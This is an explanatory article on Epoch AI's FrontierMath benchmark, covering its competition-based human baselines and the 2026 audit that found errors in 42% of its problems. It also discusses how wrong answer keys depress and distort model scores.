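Eight of the 23 problems were rated as requiring no more than undergraduate knowledge. Since only seven problems came from Tiers 1 and 2, at least one of those eight was in Tier 3, so a problem could reach that tier without requiring specialised background. o4-mini and the average team each solved about half of the eight, and the teams together solved six. Of the 15 problems with a higher background rating, o4-mini solved one and the teams together solved two.

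The competition was too short to test the ratings for creativity and execution. A team of five had 22.5 person-hours over the 4.5-hour competition, less than one for each problem. Participants who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on average on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes on each one. A team might have solved a problem rated at ten hours if it had been given ten hours to work on it.

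Epoch then used the tiers to estimate how people would do on the whole benchmark, where Tier 3 made up 40% of the problems rather than 70%. It weighted the success rate on each tier by that tier's share of the benchmark. This raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30%, and the combined score from 35% to 52%. The same method gave o4-mini about 37%, but its actual score on the full benchmark was 19%.

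Epoch suspected that the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easier than usual for their tiers. The sample was also tiny, with three Tier 2 problems representing 40% of the benchmark, so each one solved added 13 percentage points to the estimate. The 37% estimate is consistent with a model solving one problem in Tier 1, two in Tier 2 and two in Tier 3. With one fewer in Tier 2, the estimate would have been 23%.

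## The errors found after release

By June 2026 Epoch AI had found errors in 147 of FrontierMath's 350 problems, or 42%. Its first published estimate, in November 2024, was about 5%. For most of the time in between, Epoch worked with estimates of 10% or less, and it discovered how common the errors were only when it used AI to help check the mathematics.

### The estimates from 2024 and 2025

The first figure came from second reviews of a random sample of problems that had already passed peer review. Besiroglu and colleagues said in the announcement that about 5% of these problems had errors that needed correction. They made this sound normal by comparing it with the error rate in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. However, a wrong label is usually much easier to find than a wrong answer. Most people can see within seconds that a photograph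 labelled "cat" shows a dog, but a specialist may need a day to check a FrontierMath answer. A review that finds errors in 5% of the mathematics problems has therefore probably missed more errors than a review that finds them in 5% of the photographs.

In the announcement, Epoch promised to reduce the error rate through more expert review and larger bounties for reporting mistakes. Bounties work best when many people can read the material, but Epoch had published only five sample problems, so outsiders had almost nothing to check.

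In an October 2025 post for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham wrote that Epoch had originally estimated the error rate at 7%. The announcement had given 1 in 20, and neither he nor Epoch has explained the difference. Burnham added that Epoch was collecting errors as it found them and knew of uncorrected ones in only 2% of problems, or about six of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. He assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious.

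Burnham also defined an error as a fatal ambiguity in the problem statement, or a fault in the answer key or verification script. Even a simple question can be fatally ambiguous if it has two reasonable answers, because the script accepts only one. For example, there are 16 ways to colour the corners of a square red or blue if the square stays still, but only 6 if colourings that can be rotated into each other count as the same.

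In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in two Tier 4 problems that had affected scores. One was the problem with the faulty grader, which had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. The other had a mistake in its wording, which regrading could not fix, so Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and one other version of GPT-5.2 solved it. Tier 4 has 48 private problems, so each is worth about two percentage points, which was noticeable when the best models were scoring well under 50%.

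### The 2026 audit

On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged "fatal errors" in about a third of the problems in all four tiers. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. It did not define "fatal" in the notice. Burnham's list is the closest to a definition, though he applied "fatal" only to ambiguities.

The corrected dataset, v2, came out on 12 June. Epoch AI listed the number of problems it had corrected and removed, which gives these totals:

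| Tiers | Problems in v1 | Corrected | Removed | Total with errors | Share with errors | Problems in v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 128 | 43% | 295 |
| 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 19 | 38% | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 147 | 42% | 338 |

A third of 350 is about 117, so the final count was about 30 higher than the number of problems flagged in May. If some of those flags were false alarms, later checks must have found more than 30. Epoch has not said whether people or models found these additional errors.

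Epoch AI called the faults "small but critical errors" in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter published the same day as v2. In a hypothetical example, a problem asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 100. The correct answer is 1,060, but an author whose program mistakenly treats 1 as a prime will get 1,061. Nearly all of the author's work is sound and the fix takes a minute, but until someone corrects the answer, every model that submits 1,060 gets no credit.

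The word "small" fits the errors in Tiers 1 to 3 better than those in Tier 4. Epoch repaired 96% of the faulty problems in the lower tiers but only 63% of those in Tier 4. It did not explain why it removed the others. A research problem may be harder to repair if the mistake is in the theorem that made its answer computable.

Tier 4 authors could also gain from a wrong answer key, since their fee reportedly depended on o4-mini failing. But Tier 4 had a slightly lower error rate than the other tiers. With only 50 problems, a difference of five percentage points could easily be chance. The payment rule may therefore have led to some errors, but it did not make Tier 4's error rate noticeably higher.

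Epoch has published little about how it did the audit. It has not said which models it used or how many errors were in the statements, answer keys or scripts. *AI in math*, Epoch's list of its publications on the subject up to September 2026, includes no report on the audit. Glazer co-wrote the announcement that gave the 5% estimate, but he does not appear to have commented publicly on the later figures.

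Such a review might work like OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a popular test of programming skill. An automated tool first picked out 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents examined each one in detail, and a human researcher made the final decision. OpenAI judged roughly 30% of the benchmark's tasks to be broken, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

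Another method is to look for questions on which several models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder, gave twelve models from three companies 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. They found 63 wrong answer keys among 69 disputed questions, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026).

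Agreement between models should be even stronger evidence in FrontierMath. Two models can easily choose the same wrong option out of four, but they are very unlikely to reach the same wrong twelve-digit number by chance. They could still reach it by making the same mistake, such as extrapolating a pattern that fails in later cases, so a person also has to check the argument.

### Why the first estimate was too low

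A review can count only the errors that the reviewers notice. If they never mistake a sound problem for a faulty one, the rate they report is the true rate multiplied by the share of errors they catch:

reported rate = true rate × share caught

If the true error rate is 42% and the reported rate is 5%, the reviewers found 5 of every 42 errors, or about 12%. Burnham's figure of 7% for the reported rate raises that share to about 17%.

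Bad luck in choosing the sample is a much less likely explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that Epoch reviewed 20 problems and the reviewers caught every error. If 42% of all problems were faulty, the chance of finding no faulty problems in the sample would be 0.58²⁰, or about 0.002%. The chance of finding exactly one would be 20 × 0.42 × 0.58¹⁹, or about 0.027%. The chance of finding at most one would therefore be about 0.03%, or one in 3,500.

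The calculation is limited because its sample size is invented and the 2024 reviewers may have defined errors more narrowly. Some of Epoch's 2026 corrections may have clarified wording that an earlier reviewer would have accepted. Epoch also made its first estimate when the benchmark was smaller, so the problems added later could have been worse.

However, the newer problems could account for the errors only if almost all of them were faulty. The version of 26 November 2024 had 180 problems, so a 5% error rate would mean nine were faulty. If Epoch kept all 180 and added 120 to reach 300, then 119 of the 120 new problems must have had errors to bring the total in Tiers 1 to 3 to 128. It is much more likely that the early problems had many errors that nobody had noticed.

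The second review could plausibly have caught only a small share of the errors, because its reviewers saw only problems that had already passed peer review. Peer review had presumably removed the most obvious mistakes, and one expert had missed the rest.

Epoch could have estimated how many errors its reviewers were missing by asking two of them to check the same problems separately, but there is no mention of this in the announcement. If each reviewer found five errors and only one appeared on both lists, each would have found about a fifth of the other's errors. This suggests that each found about a fifth of all the errors, which would put the total at about 25 rather than the nine on the two lists combined. The estimate would be too low if both reviewers tended to overlook the same kinds of mistake.

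In 2024, models could not have helped much to find errors, because they solved so few of the problems that when a model's answer differed from the answer key, the model was nearly always wrong. By the spring of 2026, the best models were solving about half of Tiers 1 to 3, so a different answer had become a good reason to recheck the key. A model could also attempt every problem without first reading the author's argument.

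### The effect on scores and rankings

Epoch reported in the newsletter that all scores were higher on v2 but the ranking of models was similar. One would expect this if the errors lowered every model's score by about the same proportion. For example, one model might be able to solve 80% of the sound problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and another 60%, with neither getting credit for a faulty problem. With 43% of the problems faulty, they would score about 46% and 34%. The better model would still come first, but its lead would shrink from 20 points to less than 12, and both models would look much weaker than they are.

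On the same assumption, even a perfect model could have scored only 57% on Tiers 1 to 3 of v1 and 62% on Tier 4. The best models were already near the 57% limit. OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 Pro at 52.4% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 39.6% on Tier 4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 43.8% and 22.9%. If GPT-5.5 Pro got no credit for faulty problems, it had solved about 91% of the sound ones in Tiers 1 to 3.

That is probably too high, because GPT-5.5 Pro had probably received some points on faulty problems, perhaps by reading an ambiguous question as its author intended. When v2 came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the rankings with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. The rise from 52% to 87% reflects both the corrections and the difference between the two models, so it does not measure either effect alone.

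The audit also changes the meaning of Burnham's October 2025 results. He estimated that the models of the time would solve less than 70% of Tiers 1 to 3, even if Epoch kept rerunning them all. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, he concluded that about 20% were likely beyond those models. But with errors in 43% of the problems, faulty questions could account for the entire unsolved 30%.

Burnham had tested his estimate by giving GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. He took this as a sign that more attempts would not raise the score much, which was reasonable. The result is weaker evidence that the mathematics is difficult, because a model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, however many times it tries. At the overall error rate, about four of the ten problems would have been faulty, and the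 true number may have been higher because faulty problems are more likely to remain unsolved.

High scores on v2 are some evidence that the corrections worked. Because the answers are so hard to guess, a model that independently reaches the reference answer has probably confirmed it. Fable 5's results therefore suggest that no more than about 13% of the reference answers in Tiers 1 to 3, and 12% in Tier 4, are still wrong. GPT-6 Astra later scored 98% on Tier 4, which would mean that at most one of the 41 private problems has a wrong reference answer. That score is less independent evidence, though, because OpenAI has the solutions to many of these problems and Anthropic does not. Epoch had listed no further corrections by 17 November 2026.

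### How a wrong answer key marks correct answers wrong

If a problem's author has made a mistake and the model has not, the verification script marks the model's correct answer wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of physics benchmarks, separated these cases by hand. It attributed an error to the model only if the problem was well posed, the reference solution was correct and the model's answer was wrong. If the grader had rejected a correct answer, for instance because the model wrote it in an equivalent form, the audit classed this as a grader error. It attributed defective questions and wrong reference solutions to the benchmark. A missing assumption counted against the benchmark only if a solver needed it and could not work it out from the rest of the question.

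In January 2026 Epoch found a mistake in the wording of one of FrontierMath's public problems and realised that several models had been solving it correctly as written. Their answer was 281718171540, while the key contained the answer to the question the author had meant to ask. Large answers make a problem harder to guess, but they also make mistakes in the key harder to spot, because nobody can tell by looking at a number of that size whether it is right.

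A model can also get credit for a wrong answer if it repeats the author's mistake or saw the wrong key during training. A model that had memorised all the reference answers could have scored far above 57% on Tiers 1 to 3 of v1. No score in OpenAI's list was that high, which is weak evidence against wholesale memorisation, though a model could still have learned some answers.

In September 2026, Epoch announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems with no answer key. Models have to prove or disprove statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. This removes the risk of a wrong reference answer, though the person who translates a problem into Lean can still misstate it.

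Errors in an answer key distort scores more as models improve. Suppose that 42 of 100 problems have wrong keys, and that a weak model answers 10 of the 100 correctly. It loses credit for about 4 correct answers, a small part of its 94 apparent failures. A strong model that answers 90 correctly loses credit for about 38, so it appears to fail 48 problems when it failed only 10.
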